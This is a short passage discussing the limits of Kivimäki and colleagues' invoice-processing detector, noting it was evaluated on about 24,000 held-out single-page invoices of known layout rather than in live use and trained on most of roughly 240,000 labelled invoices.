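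Kivimäki and colleagues calculated these figures from about 24,000 held-out invoices and did not report results from live use. They included only single-page invoices with a known layout, which are probably easier than invoices in general. The method also needed many labels. They trained the detector on most of the dataset's invoices, which numbered about 240,000 and all had known correct values.
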